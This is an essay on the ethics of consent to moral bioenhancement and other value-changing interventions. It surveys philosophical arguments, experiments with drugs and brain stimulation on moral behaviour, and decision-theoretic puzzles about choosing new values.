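# Consent to moral bioenhancement and other interventions that change a person's values

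## What moral bioenhancement is and what consent requires

Moral bioenhancement is the use of drugs, brain stimulation or other biomedical means to give a person morally better motives or behaviour. Suppose a doctor offers a healthy woman, Anna, a pill that would make her permanently more compassionate. Anna loves her family, enjoys her work and is about as kind to strangers as most people. After the pill, strangers' distress would move her much more than it does now. She would probably give away more money and spend more evenings helping other people, and some of her present pleasures would seem selfish to her.

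The doctor needs Anna's consent, and Anna can only decide by what she cares about today. After the change, she will have to live by the new values and will care about different things. The terms "earlier self" and "later self" refer here to Anna before and after the change, and leave open whether two persons exist. The earlier self can agree, committing the later self to a life judged by standards the later self will not share, or refuse by standards the later self would have found too narrow.

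The puzzle extends beyond moral bioenhancement to any value-changing intervention, meaning anything done to a person that alters what they care about, whether or not that is its purpose. *A practical approach to the ethical use of memory modulating technologies* describes a patient who agrees to have a traumatic memory erased and then regrets the loss once the trauma no longer troubles them. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, discuss people who agree to the later removal of a brain implant and then come to experience the implant as part of themselves. They call this a diachronic consent problem (one that stretches across time), and they separate the question of whether the consent was valid when given from the question of whether it keeps its authority after the person has changed.

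### Douglas's definition and the Smith case

The current debate dates from 2008, when a special issue of the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* carried two papers on moral bioenhancement. Six years later, Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014) reviewed 85 articles in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*. Many later writers start from the definition in one of the two original papers, *Moral Enhancement* by Douglas (2008). Douglas counts a change that someone makes to herself as a moral enhancement if she can reasonably expect it to leave her with "morally better future motives, taken in sum", than she would otherwise have had.

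Douglas defines a motive as a psychological state or process that will make a person act if no opposing motive stops it, so meeting his definition of moral enhancement doesn't guarantee better character or conduct. "Taken in sum" means that the whole set of motives has to improve, even if one or two of them get worse. The definition depends on what one could reasonably expect beforehand, because otherwise nobody could tell in advance whether a pill was an enhancement. It compares the resulting motives with those the person would have had without the change, which may differ from the ones she has now.

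Philosophers disagree about whether good motives consist of correct reasoning, sympathy or a mixture of the two. Douglas avoids this dispute by focusing on emotions that are bad on any plausible view, or that interfere with every candidate for a good motive. He calls these counter-moral emotions, and his examples are a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression. Racial aversion can bias someone who is trying to weigh two people's claims fairly, and it can also inhibit sympathy, so weakening it should improve a person's motives whichever theory is right. Douglas then imagines a man called Smith and makes five assumptions about him.

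1. By taking a pill, or undergoing some other biomedical intervention, Smith can expect to have better motives afterwards than he would otherwise have had.
2. Without it, he can expect to have at least some motives that are bad, and not merely less good than they might be.
3. The pill works by weakening one or more of his emotions.
4. It has no effects except the psychological changes needed for the better motives, and whatever follows from those changes.
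5. Smith is free to take it or not, and if he takes it he does so for the best possible reasons.

Douglas concludes that it is probably permissible for Smith to take the pill. He compares Smith with Jones, who could reach the same result by reflecting on her emotions and training herself out of them. Jones clearly has some reason to do this, and the obvious explanations (the good consequences and the concern for other people) also apply to Smith. Douglas is arguing against the claim that biomedical enhancement is never permissible, so he needs only one good counterexample. He leaves open whether a society may develop or permit such drugs, since people might also use them to make themselves more selfish.

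However, these assumptions already answer much of the question of consent. Douglas stipulates that the change is an improvement, that there are no side effects and that Smith chooses freely and well. A real patient has none of these guarantees. Douglas also asks whether Smith would lose something by changing so much, and answers that people have reason to keep a fundamental trait only if it has some value, which Smith's aggression need not have. This is persuasive for Smith but less so for Anna. Her pill strengthens an emotion instead of weakening one, and Douglas himself says that extra sympathy improves a person who feels little of it but probably not a person already overwhelmed by it. The pill would also reduce the attention Anna gives to her family and her work, and that attention clearly has value.

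### The argument from catastrophic harm

In the other 2008 paper, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue for moral bioenhancement for a much larger purpose, the survival of humanity. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu 2011), which defends the argument against the bioethicist John Harris, begins from the claim that it is easier to harm than to benefit. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but very few ever get the chance to save as many, because a rescue requires that people are already in danger and that the rescuer happens to be in the right place. Persson and Savulescu compare a human life to a house of cards, which falls if one card is taken away and stays up only if nearly all of them stay in place.

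Harris's better-known objection is that moral enhancement would remove the freedom to do wrong, but in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) he also calls this first claim absurd. He cites the passenger who overpowered a bomber in December 2009 on a flight to Detroit with 290 people aboard. Persson and Savulescu reply that such rescues happen, but that nobody can arrange to be in a position to perform one. Their reply seems more convincing. In any case, their argument mainly requires that many people be able to cause enormous harm, whether or not they can also do enormous good.

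In the middle of the last century, a few states acquired the power to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect that in this century perhaps millions of people will acquire such power, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. Only a tiny fraction of people would have to be wicked enough to use it for a catastrophe to happen. If one person in a million were that wicked, a world of eight billion would contain eight thousand of them. The worst outcome is what Persson and Savulescu call Ultimate Harm, which means making worthwhile life on the planet impossible forever.

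Persson and Savulescu argue that human moral dispositions are too narrow for people with that much power. Altruism and the sense of justice evolved while humans lived in small groups with simple tools, and they still extend far more readily to relatives and fellow group members than to strangers, distant countries or future generations. Moral education works against this, but slowly. Persson and Savulescu think that moral improvement since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates has been small compared with technical progress. They suspect this is partly because a person can know what is right and still not want it strongly enough to overcome selfish or xenophobic impulses. They also think, citing evidence from identical twins, that altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis. They conclude that humanity should urgently seek biomedical means of strengthening both, and use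 them alongside education.

The step from the slowness of education to biomedical means is the most open to doubt. Harris answers that education, law and public disapproval have reduced racism dramatically within a hundred years. Persson and Savulescu point to Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s as signs of how much xenophobia survives beneath the surface. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* observes that it ultimately matters whether a disposition is undesirable and can be changed, not where it came from. The argument therefore needs a treatment that works more than it needs an evolutionary story. Persson and Savulescu admit that no such treatment is imminent, and in the later *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement* they disclaim any "magic bullet", so their argument is a case for research.

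It is also an odd reason to give a patient, because doctors usually recommend a treatment for the patient's own good. In *Moral enhancement and the good life*, Zohny (2018) works through cases in which better motives leave a person worse off, and Anna's pill could easily do that to her. The benefits would go to strangers, and the largest would come only if a great many other people changed too. The eight thousand would probably not volunteer, and Persson and Savulescu held in 2008 that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory.

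### What makes consent valid, and what it does

Suppose the doctor slips the pill into Anna's coffee. He wrongs her, even if she becomes a better person and later thanks him. Her consent would have made the same act permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats consent as a legitimacy requirement, meaning that without it a substantial intervention in the body or private sphere of a capable adult is impermissible, even if doctors recommend it and other people would benefit, unless third parties are in severe jeopardy. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd calls consent's power to make an act permissible its "moral magic". For example, if the owner agrees, taking a coat is accepting a gift rather than stealing.

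Consent is valid when the person has the capacity to decide, has adequate information and acts voluntarily. Capacity means the ability to make the particular decision at hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* lists four abilities on which nearly all theorists agree: communicating a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, and reasoning about the options. It also describes a study in which Tan and colleagues interviewed ten young women with anorexia nervosa. The women scored about as well as healthy people on the most widely used test of capacity, although they told the interviewers that being thin mattered more to them than family, friends or life. Many people find that result troubling, and some philosophers would add a requirement about values. But the usual tests deliberately do not assess a person's values, so that doctors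 cannot disqualify patients for wanting unusual things. Anna therefore passes both before and after the pill, and a capacity test cannot settle whether to follow her earlier or later wishes.

The requirement that consent be informed is harder to meet. Courts have used different standards for what a doctor must disclose: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would find relevant given her own idea of a good life. The third standard generally suits medicine well, but it relies on the patient's values staying the same, and Anna's pill changes them. The patient must also understand what she is told. People consent to an act under a description, so someone who agrees to "a pill for kindness" might refuse "a pill that will make you ashamed of your holidays", even though both phrases describe the same pill.

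Consent is not voluntary if it is coerced. On the usual philosophical definition, the doctor would coerce Anna if he threatened to leave her much worse off than she is now, or than she ought to be, for refusing the pill. Many bioethicists also worry about undue inducement, an offer so attractive that it clouds the person's judgement.

Even when all the conditions hold, consent has more than one purpose. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, distinguishes waiving a protection, so that the doctor no longer trespasses, from helping a patient choose the treatment that fits her values. A patient who understands a hip replacement can both authorise it and work out whether it is right for her. Anna can authorise the pill, but whether it is right for her may have one answer before she takes it and another afterwards. This is also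 a problem for one of the oldest defences of consent, which bioethicists take from John Stuart Mill, that people are usually the best judges of their own good. Anna may judge her own good differently after taking the pill, and the defence doesn't settle which judgement to follow.

### Three depths of change

How serious the disagreement is depends on how much the intervention changes what a person cares about. The shallowest change helps someone act more reliably on values he already holds. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, reads Persson and Savulescu's project largely as a remedy for weakness of will. *Rage against the authority machines* quotes one of their definitions, on which a moral enhancer strengthens the disposition to do what one thinks one morally ought to do. A man might believe that he should never shout at his children, yet shout anyway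 and feel ashamed each time. A drug that calmed his temper would serve an aim he already had, and he would judge it by the same values before and after taking it. His consent raises little beyond the ordinary medical questions about risks and side effects. Such a drug does not guarantee moral improvement, since fanatics are often sincere about their duties too, and it might help them carry those duties out.

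Anna's pill goes further, because it changes the weights she gives to values she already has. *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* proposes a change of this kind, weakening self-interest so that people's existing moral feelings count for more. In an invented example, Anna gives her own good (including her family's) a weight of 0.7 and the good of strangers 0.3. She can choose a comfortable job that would bring 10 units of good to her and 2 to strangers, or a charitable one that would bring 5 to her and 9 to strangers. By her present weights, the comfortable job scores 7.6 and the charitable one 6.2. If the pill shifts the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, the comfortable job scores 5.2 and the charitable one 7.4. Before taking the pill, Anna can know exactly which job she would take afterwards and still regard taking it as a loss, while her later self would regard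 refusing the pill as a loss. More information would not resolve this disagreement, because the two selves agree about the facts.

But Anna might already think that she cares too little about strangers. She would then have a meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences, and the pill would bring her closer to what she wants to be. Her case would be more like that of the man with the temper. The depth of a change therefore depends partly on what the person thought of her old values, and two patients may be in quite different positions when they consent to the same shift in weights.

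The deepest change gives a person new ends. Persson and Savulescu mention hormonal castration, which lowers a paedophile's sex drive and so his risk of offending, and say that a treatment that redirected his desires towards adults would be better. The patient would come to want something he may never have wanted. He could still have strong reasons for agreeing if he dreads harming a child, since the new desire would then be supported by a value he already holds.

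Often no old value can do this. The philosopher L. A. Paul, whose work Jacobs draws on, imagines an offer to become a vampire. Nobody can know what a vampire's life is like before becoming one, and a person who now loves sunbathing and refuses meat on principle would find both attitudes repugnant afterwards. Paul's everyday example is having a first child. She calls such events transformative experiences because they teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise and also change her core preferences. The person deciding lacks information she seems to need, and the values she would use to weigh it are about to change. Jacobs concludes that a patient facing such a change may be able to waive her protection but cannot choose in line with her values. *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* disputes this conclusion.

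How deeply a drug changes a person depends on the person as well as the drug. A tablet that dampens anger might help one man keep a resolution he made years ago. Another man may regard his anger at injustice as the best thing about him, and the same tablet would leave him with different priorities. To know what either man was agreeing to, a doctor would have to know how the drug affects moral feeling and behaviour, and what the patient cared about before taking it.

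## What drugs and brain stimulation do to moral judgement and behaviour

Anna's imaginary pill doubled the weight she gives to strangers, from 0.3 to 0.6. In the closest real experiment so far, a similar weight rose from 0.13 to 0.15. In *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026) passed a weak alternating current through the scalps of students in Zurich while the students chose between ways of splitting money with an anonymous partner. They used the current to push a frontal and a parietal region of the brain into step. Their laboratory had earlier found that electrical activity in these two regions rose and fell more closely together in more generous people, at a fast rhythm called gamma.

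The 44 students in the analysis took the costly, generous option in 16% of trials under this stimulation, compared with 15% under sham stimulation (brief bursts of current that feel much the same) and 14% under a slower rhythm that served as a control. Because the researchers had predicted the direction of the effect, they used one-tailed tests, which gave p-values of about 0.03. Two-tailed tests would have given p-values just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The estimated weight on the partner's payoff has firmer statistical support, although it comes from the same choices. Each block of stimulation lasted about two minutes, and nobody measured what the students did after the current stopped.

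Small effects like this are typical. *tDCS effect on prosocial behavior* (Yuan, Tolomeo and colleagues, 2021) pooled trials of transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), which uses a steady current. A single session of the kind meant to excite the cortex increased prosocial behaviour by 0.27 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the stimulated group would behave more generously than one from the sham group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the current had no effect. The results were also inconsistent across trials.

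### Serotonin and the price of pain

The largest changes come from citalopram, a common antidepressant that prolongs the action of serotonin in the brain. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), Crockett, Siegel and colleagues gave 89 healthy volunteers either a placebo or a single 30 mg dose of citalopram. Each volunteer then made 172 choices that traded money for themselves against mildly painful electric shocks to either themselves or a stranger. At the end, a computer picked one of the choices, and the experimenters carried it out.

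The researchers summarised each person's choices with a number, κ (kappa), for aversion to harm. If switching to another option brings Δm more money and Δs more shocks, then, leaving aside an adjustment for loss aversion, the value of switching is:

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Someone with a κ of 0 will accept any number of shocks for a profit, and someone with a κ close to 1 will pay a lot to avoid a single shock. Each volunteer had one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's.

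On placebo, the volunteers in effect charged 35p per shock to themselves and 44p per shock to the stranger. Most people charge more for a stranger's pain in this task, a pattern called hyperaltruism. On citalopram, the prices rose to 60p and 73p. Over the whole task, volunteers on the drug chose 35 fewer shocks for the stranger and 30 fewer for themselves. The effect was greater in people who received a higher dose for their body weight, which makes it more likely that the drug was responsible.

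However, citalopram made the volunteers more averse to pain in general, and it increased their concern for the stranger no more than their concern for themselves. A person who took it hoping to become less selfish would instead become more reluctant to hurt anyone, including herself. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes a possible mechanism, in which serotonin makes people hold back when they expect something bad to happen. Holding back is good when someone is tempted to hurt another person for money, but less good when they ought to step in.

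A parallel experiment with 86 people found a different effect for a 150 mg dose of levodopa, which doctors prescribe for Parkinson's disease. Volunteers on levodopa no longer charged reliably more for the stranger's pain than for their own, and they gave the stranger about ten more shocks than volunteers on placebo did. The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence for citalopram's. Nobody developed either drug to change moral attitudes, but patients take both for years. A single dose in healthy volunteers is poor evidence of what years of treatment do to a patient's values, but it gives some reason to study the question.

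Crockett had already tested citalopram in 2010, with moral dilemmas such as whether to kill one innocent person to save five. Volunteers on the drug were more likely to call the harmful act forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. The drug had weaker effects on people who scored low on empathy, who would presumably have the most need of a moral enhancer.

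### Oxytocin, trust and outsiders

Oxytocin is a hormone that researchers usually give as a nasal spray. In 2005, a team led by the economist Ernst Fehr reported that it made people entrust more money to a stranger. In their trust game, the experimenter multiplies whatever the first player hands over, and the second player decides how much to give back. Oxytocin became a standard example of a possible moral enhancer, and Kudlek still listed it among the promising findings in 2022.

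By then the original result was in serious doubt. Six studies had failed to replicate it by 2015, according to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, and *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?* found that research on blood levels of the hormone and on oxytocin-related genes was no more convincing. In *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015) twice failed to reproduce one of the hormone's largest reported effects, using a task in which people show trust by how open they leave an envelope containing their confidential answers.

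Fehr then joined a large replication, published in 2020, for which the researchers registered their predictions in advance. According to *Oxytocin and Trust*, an account of the work, some participants sat in private cubicles and never met, while others first sat together in groups of eight, much as in the original experiment. The team concluded that they could no longer endorse the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust. In *Oxytocin, individual differences, and trust game behavior*, Kroll and colleagues ran another registered replication with 211 people and combined the results with data from the 321 people in the 2020 study. They found that any effect was too small for most laboratories to study, and they saw no sign that it depended on how trusting people were to begin with.

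Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2025) have since reopened the question in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*. They fixed their hypothesis beforehand and recruited 359 men whose questionnaire answers showed little trust in others. They chose only men so that they could compare the results with earlier studies, according to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*. Oxytocin increased the amount the men entrusted by about 15%. This is the best evidence so far that oxytocin affects trust, but it is hard to reconcile with the result from Kroll and colleagues. Perhaps the effect exists only in distrustful men who decide anonymously. Even for them, more trust is not clearly a moral improvement, since a man may have become distrustful because people cheated him.

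An average can also hide opposite effects. In *Early life adversity shapes neural and behavioural responses to oxytocin*, Marsh, Jeske and colleagues (2026) gave 54 healthy men a spray containing either a placebo or 24 international units of oxytocin, a common dose. About 40 minutes later, the men could donate from a €60 allowance to strangers in need. Across all 54, oxytocin had no reliable effect on donations. But men who reported little childhood adversity gave €20.01 on placebo and €9.46 on oxytocin, while men who reported more gave €8.22 on placebo and €15.68 on oxytocin. Each of the four groups contained only 10 to 17 men, so these differences may well shrink in a larger study. If the pattern is real, though, a doctor who quoted only the average effect would mislead patients from either background.

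Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, tested 46 people on both oxytocin and placebo, using choices between money and shocks like those in the citalopram experiment. On placebo, participants spared a stranger more than themselves when they stood to gain money, but not when they were trying to avoid losing it. Oxytocin restored the extra concern for the stranger when money could be lost. But it also made participants choose more pain for money more often overall, so it is unclear whether the change counts as moral improvement.

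Oxytocin's effects may also depend on whether the other person belongs to one's own group. *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder* cites a meta-analysis in which oxytocin increased trust in members of one's own group but had no effect on trust in outsiders. Zhang and colleagues mention experiments in which it encouraged both cooperation within a group and defensive aggression against a rival group. This side effect would be especially bad for Persson and Savulescu, who want to extend altruism beyond the group. But the meta-analysis predates the large replications, and the evidence for favouritism may prove as weak as the evidence for increased trust.

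### Honesty, fairness and aggression

Most stimulation research on moral behaviour targets the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Researchers use either tDCS or transcranial magnetic stimulation, which sends magnetic pulses through the skull. In tDCS, anodal current is supposed to make the cortex beneath the electrode more excitable and cathodal current less so, and slow magnetic pulses are also supposed to quieten it. Darby and Pascual-Leone (2017), in *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, warn that the actual effects on the brain are uncertain. They collected results such as these:

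| Target | Stimulation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (the upper, outer part) | Magnetic pulses, one per second for 15 minutes | People accepted more unfair offers (+35.4%) |
| Right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Cathodal current, 1.5 mA for 10 minutes | People accepted more unfair offers (+21.2%) |
| Left or right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Magnetic pulses, one per second for 30 minutes | People punished offenders less but blamed them as much |
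| Right prefrontal cortex | Anodal current, 1 mA | People gave more when the recipient could punish them (+33.5%) and less when he could not |
| Front of the prefrontal cortex | Cathodal current, 1 mA for 18 minutes | People lied more skilfully and felt less guilty |
| Left and right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Current in either direction, 2 mA for 20 minutes | People told more lies |
| Medial prefrontal cortex | Anodal current, 1 mA for 20 minutes | People showed less racial bias on a reaction-time test |

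In the experiments on unfair offers, participants still judged the offers to be unfair but were less willing to give up money to punish the person who made them. Citalopram had the same effect in a 2010 experiment. Researchers might call this an improvement if they are interested in aggression, or a loss if they are interested in justice. The anger that leads people to retaliate also leads them to protest, so an intervention that reduces retaliation may also reduce protest.

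The result on giving is just as ambiguous. Anodal current made people more generous when the recipient could punish them and less generous when they could keep the money without being punished. Darby and Pascual-Leone suggest that it strengthened adherence to social norms rather than altruism. Someone who wanted to become kinder might therefore become more obedient to social norms instead.

Experiments on honesty have produced little that a patient could rely on. *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* describes the results of prefrontal tDCS on lying as contradictory and the effects as negligible. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Does Gender Make a Difference in Deception?*, found that men were more honest than women under sham stimulation and that the difference disappeared under one arrangement of the electrodes, so the same current may affect men and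 women differently. Stimulation further back in the brain, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, produced a more encouraging result. In *Stimulating the Right Temporoparietal Junction with tDCS Decreases Deception in Moral Hypocrisy*, when participants' reports would be revealed, 74% of those stimulated deceived their partners, compared with 94% under sham stimulation, in groups of about 30. The experiment found no reliable difference when the reports stayed hidden.

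Aggression has been studied in enough experiments to give a clearer answer. Denson, Choy and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta‐Analysis of the Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on Anger*, combined 93 results from 25 sham-controlled experiments that used anodal current. The average effect was −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.24), so on average the current had no detectable effect. Eighteen of the 25 experiments gave a single session. Their average statistical power was 0.33, so a typical experiment would miss a real effect about two times in three. Small experiments that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it, and journals are more likely to publish positive results, so the older figures in the table are probably too high.

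The current might still have subtler effects. In *Targeting aggression with prefrontal high-definition transcranial direct current stimulation* (2026), Lasogga, Hofhansel and colleagues used smaller electrodes to aim at the right inferior frontal gyrus, a region involved in self-restraint. They gave 41 healthy men either 20 minutes of current at 1.5 mA or sham stimulation, then had them compete in a reaction-time contest in which they chose punishments for their opponent. The stimulated men were no less aggressive overall, but they responded less to provocation. Each step up in provocation raised their chosen punishment by 0.20 points, compared with 0.31 in the sham group.

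Lasogga and colleagues also report that earlier results varied with the people tested. One arrangement of electrodes reduced aggression in men who abused alcohol, but in other studies it increased aggression or had no effect. The reverse arrangement reduced aggression in methamphetamine users and increased it in healthy people.

### Whether moral bioenhancement is feasible

Philosophers argued about these findings long before the larger studies appeared. John Harris and the bioethicist Sarah Chan called serotonin a "moral de-enhancer". They asked whether Jasper Schuringa, the passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight to Detroit, would have acted if a drug had made him more averse to harming people. *NORMAL HUMAN VARIATION* replies that the evidence on citalopram came from hypothetical dilemmas about harming innocent people, where there is often no agreed answer. But almost everybody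 agrees that Schuringa did the right thing. The other passengers stayed in their seats out of fear, not because they thought it wrong to stop a terrorist.

The reply is right that someone who refuses to shock a stranger for money might still tackle a bomber, but it understates the evidence. In the 2010 experiment, people on citalopram also rejected fewer unfair offers, and rejecting an offer is a small way of hurting someone who has behaved badly. The point about fear may even support Harris and Chan. Crockett and colleagues concluded from their volunteers' response times that citalopram made them more cautious, and greater caution might have kept Schuringa from tackling the bomber.

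Darby and Pascual-Leone have a more general reason for doubt. They think morality depends on several interacting capacities, such as aversion to harm, empathy and the ability to understand other people's intentions, and that strengthening any one of them will improve behaviour in some situations and worsen it in others. More empathy, for example, might make someone kinder to her own group and harsher towards its enemies. They still think stimulation could help on average, especially in people who start with little of some moral motivation, but they find it hard to imagine a technology powerful enough for Persson and Savulescu's purposes.

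Kudlek discusses a proposal by the philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues to improve people's control over empathy, rather than change how much of it they feel. People with this control could recognise when empathy is appropriate, and feel or suppress it accordingly. This would avoid many of the problems above, because they could be gentle with a frightened child and firm with a cheat. However, none of the experiments described here produced anything like this control. It also requires knowing when empathy is appropriate, which is a large part of what people disagree about in ethics.

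The sceptics are clearly right about existing interventions, but experiments too small to detect a moderate effect cannot rule out better ones. Persson and Savulescu ask only for research, so they can accept nearly all of these results, but a doctor treating a patient now has to decide before that research is done.

### What a doctor could tell Anna

Suppose Anna asks her doctor for the nearest available thing to the compassion pill, and he considers citalopram. He could tell her that one dose raised the price volunteers put on a stranger's pain by about two-thirds while the drug was at its peak. But he would not know whether it would make her treat her neighbours any better, because the volunteers decided anonymously, for small sums, on a single occasion, and Crockett and colleagues warn that hypothetical moral judgements do not always predict real decisions. He also would not know whether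 the effect would last through months of treatment, or whether she would respond as the average volunteer did.

The experiments give some support for telling Anna either "you may become more reluctant to hurt people" or "you may put up with more unfairness." An honest doctor would tell her both and admit that he does not know which would matter more in her life.

Patients often agree to treatments whose results are uncertain, and Anna could validly agree to try citalopram in a trial if she understood how little anyone knows about its effects. She would be consenting to an experiment on her moral attitudes. She could not yet consent to becoming more compassionate, because no known drug or form of brain stimulation reliably gives a person a value she has chosen. Psychedelics and implanted electrodes may change people more deeply, but doctors cannot use them to instil a chosen value either.

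## Whether it can be rational to choose different values

Suppose someone invents a pill that reliably makes people more compassionate, and the doctor can tell Anna exactly how she would live after taking it. She would still have to decide whether to take it. Suppose she rates the two possible lives from 0 to 100. By her present values, refusing the pill scores 60 and taking it scores 40. By the values the pill would give her, refusing scores 20 and taking it scores 90.

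### Why expected utility theory gives no answer

Economists and philosophers usually analyse choices with expected utility theory. A person's utility for an outcome is a number that measures how much she values it, and her expected utility for an option is:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

Here a is the option, s is a way the world might turn out, P is how likely she thinks s is if she chooses a, and U is her utility for the result. A rational person picks an option with the highest V. A learner driver, for example, should weigh how much practice would improve her chance of passing the test against how much she would mind losing her evenings.

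The formula contains only one utility function, U. This causes no trouble for the learner, who will probably value a licence as much after the test as before it. But Anna's choice determines which of two utility functions she will have. She should refuse the pill if U is her present function and take it if U is her later one, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them.

Some philosophers deny that there is a gap. Villiger's (2024) survey, *Transformative Experience*, reports Yoaav Isaacs's reply that standard theory uses only current preferences, so Anna should refuse. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, considers a subtler version of this reply, in which Anna's present utilities already include how much she cares about what she will want later. He grants that this would be correct if utilities only summarized a person's preferences between options. But he takes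 them to be real strengths of desire, which cause hope, disappointment and action. On that view, Anna still has to decide how much weight to give her present desires and the ones she would have later. Pettigrew seems right that this question is open, since Anna can sensibly wonder whether she is giving her later self enough consideration.

### Not knowing what it is like

L. A. Paul's argument about transformative experience raises two difficulties, one about ignorance and one about changing preferences. In *Becoming a Vampire*, Paul (2014) imagines that you are offered the chance to become a vampire after all your friends have accepted. They love their new lives but cannot explain why to a human.

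The difficulty about ignorance arises at the start of the calculation, because to choose rationally a person has to assign a value to each outcome before multiplying it by the outcome's probability. In many of life's large decisions, much of that value is what Paul calls subjective value, which depends on what it would be like to live the outcome. A person normally finds this by imagining herself there, but Paul holds that she can do so only for kinds of experience she has already had. If the outcome is wholly new to her, she cannot assign it a value.

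In a talk published by Edge, Paul illustrates this with a breakfast in Thailand. You can have pineapple, which you like, or durian, which you have never tasted and which some people call ambrosia and others find repulsive. You cannot choose by asking which taste you prefer, because the utility of tasting durian is "not defined" for you. You can order durian just to find out what it is like. It is much harder to decide that way about having a first child, or about a cochlear implant for a man who has always been deaf and has built his life around the Deaf community.

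The usual reply is that people can rely on others' reports of an experience they haven't had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a mystery box proposed by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa. Everyone who looks into the box enjoys it, though nobody can describe what they saw, and it seems perfectly rational to look. Paul answers that someone who relies on such reports does not choose authentically, because she has not assigned the experience's value herself. This does not show that the choice is irrational, and Paul allows exceptions. Villiger mentions heroin, which a person can authentically refuse because science predicts its long-term effects so well.

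According to Villiger, a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. If so, Paul faces a more awkward problem. Imagination may be a poor guide to parenthood, but Paul would need to explain why that matters more for parenthood than for ordinary decisions.

Anna's ignorance is only partial. She has felt compassion before, and has probably had days when a stranger's distress stayed with her until the evening. Those days give her some idea of what the pill would do, although she may not foresee what a whole life of them would be like. She should be more careful with statistics because, as the philosopher Sarah Moss points out, a figure for people in general gives you knowledge about yourself only if you can rule out belonging to a group with a different figure. In the small oxytocin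 experiment described earlier, men with different childhoods responded in opposite ways to the same spray. Medical consent raises separate questions about how much a patient has to know, but ignorance alone does not make it irrational for Anna to take the pill.

### Whose preferences count

The difficulty about preferences would remain even if Anna could imagine her later life perfectly. Paul describes someone who is happily child-free and considers this part of who she is. Suppose all the research and the testimony of every parent she knows indicate that she would come to think parenthood the best way to live. If she aims for the life she would rate most highly once she was living it, she should have a child. But she would then be replacing the self she values with one she does not want to be, and Paul concludes that rationality can involve "a kind of self-alienation". Good evidence removes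 her ignorance, but it also reveals that her present and later preferences conflict.

Paul proposes that people should make such choices by asking whether they want to discover who they will become. The value of discovery does not depend on whether the new life turns out well, so a person who wants to discover this can act on a preference she has now, without pretending to know what she will find.

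Few philosophers have accepted this proposal. As Villiger explains, if the unknown feel of an outcome can outweigh every other value, it should be able to outweigh the value of discovery too. Wanting to discover something also doesn't help you choose when both options would transform you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a person who has a child for the sake of discovery seems to decide without any concern for the child.

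The philosopher Agnes Callard's objection is the most serious one for Anna. If discovery is valuable for its own sake, nothing makes one discovery worth more than another. Anna would learn just as much about who she could become from a pill that made her cruel. Curiosity might settle her choice between two changes she already finds acceptable, but it cannot show that compassion is worth choosing.

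### Attempts to find a single utility function

Pettigrew discusses three ways to avoid the conflict by finding one utility function that settles it. One assumes that a person's deeper values never change. You might prefer lemon sorbet on Monday and dark chocolate ice cream on Friday. If someone offers on Monday to deliver a tub on Friday, you should ask for chocolate, because you value pleasure throughout and only its source changes.

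This works well for ice cream but less well for Pettigrew's main example, Aneri, who is choosing between jobs as a police officer and a conservation officer. She now dislikes the conformity of police work but would come to value it if she joined. The only thing she clearly values throughout is living in a way she approves of at the time. If that is what counts, Aneri should join the police, and Anna should take the pill, because a life she would rate at 90 while living it is better than one she would rate at 60. Pettigrew objects that this makes it too easy to abandon one's values. Someone who would trade any commitment for one that was easier to satisfy hardly seems committed to anything.

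Another approach appeals to meta-preferences, the utilities a person assigns to having particular utilities. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values seriousness and not frivolity but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. This wish supports spending time with a more light-hearted friend. Anna might similarly wish that strangers mattered more to her. However, meta-preferences often change along with the preferences they are about, so Anna might approve of her present values before the pill and of her new ones afterwards. It is also not obvious that meta-preferences should take priority over first-order preferences. If Anna wishes she cared more about strangers, she could resolve the conflict by caring more or by deciding that the wish was only guilt. Pettigrew finds no principled reason why rationality should require her to change her first-order values instead of the wish.

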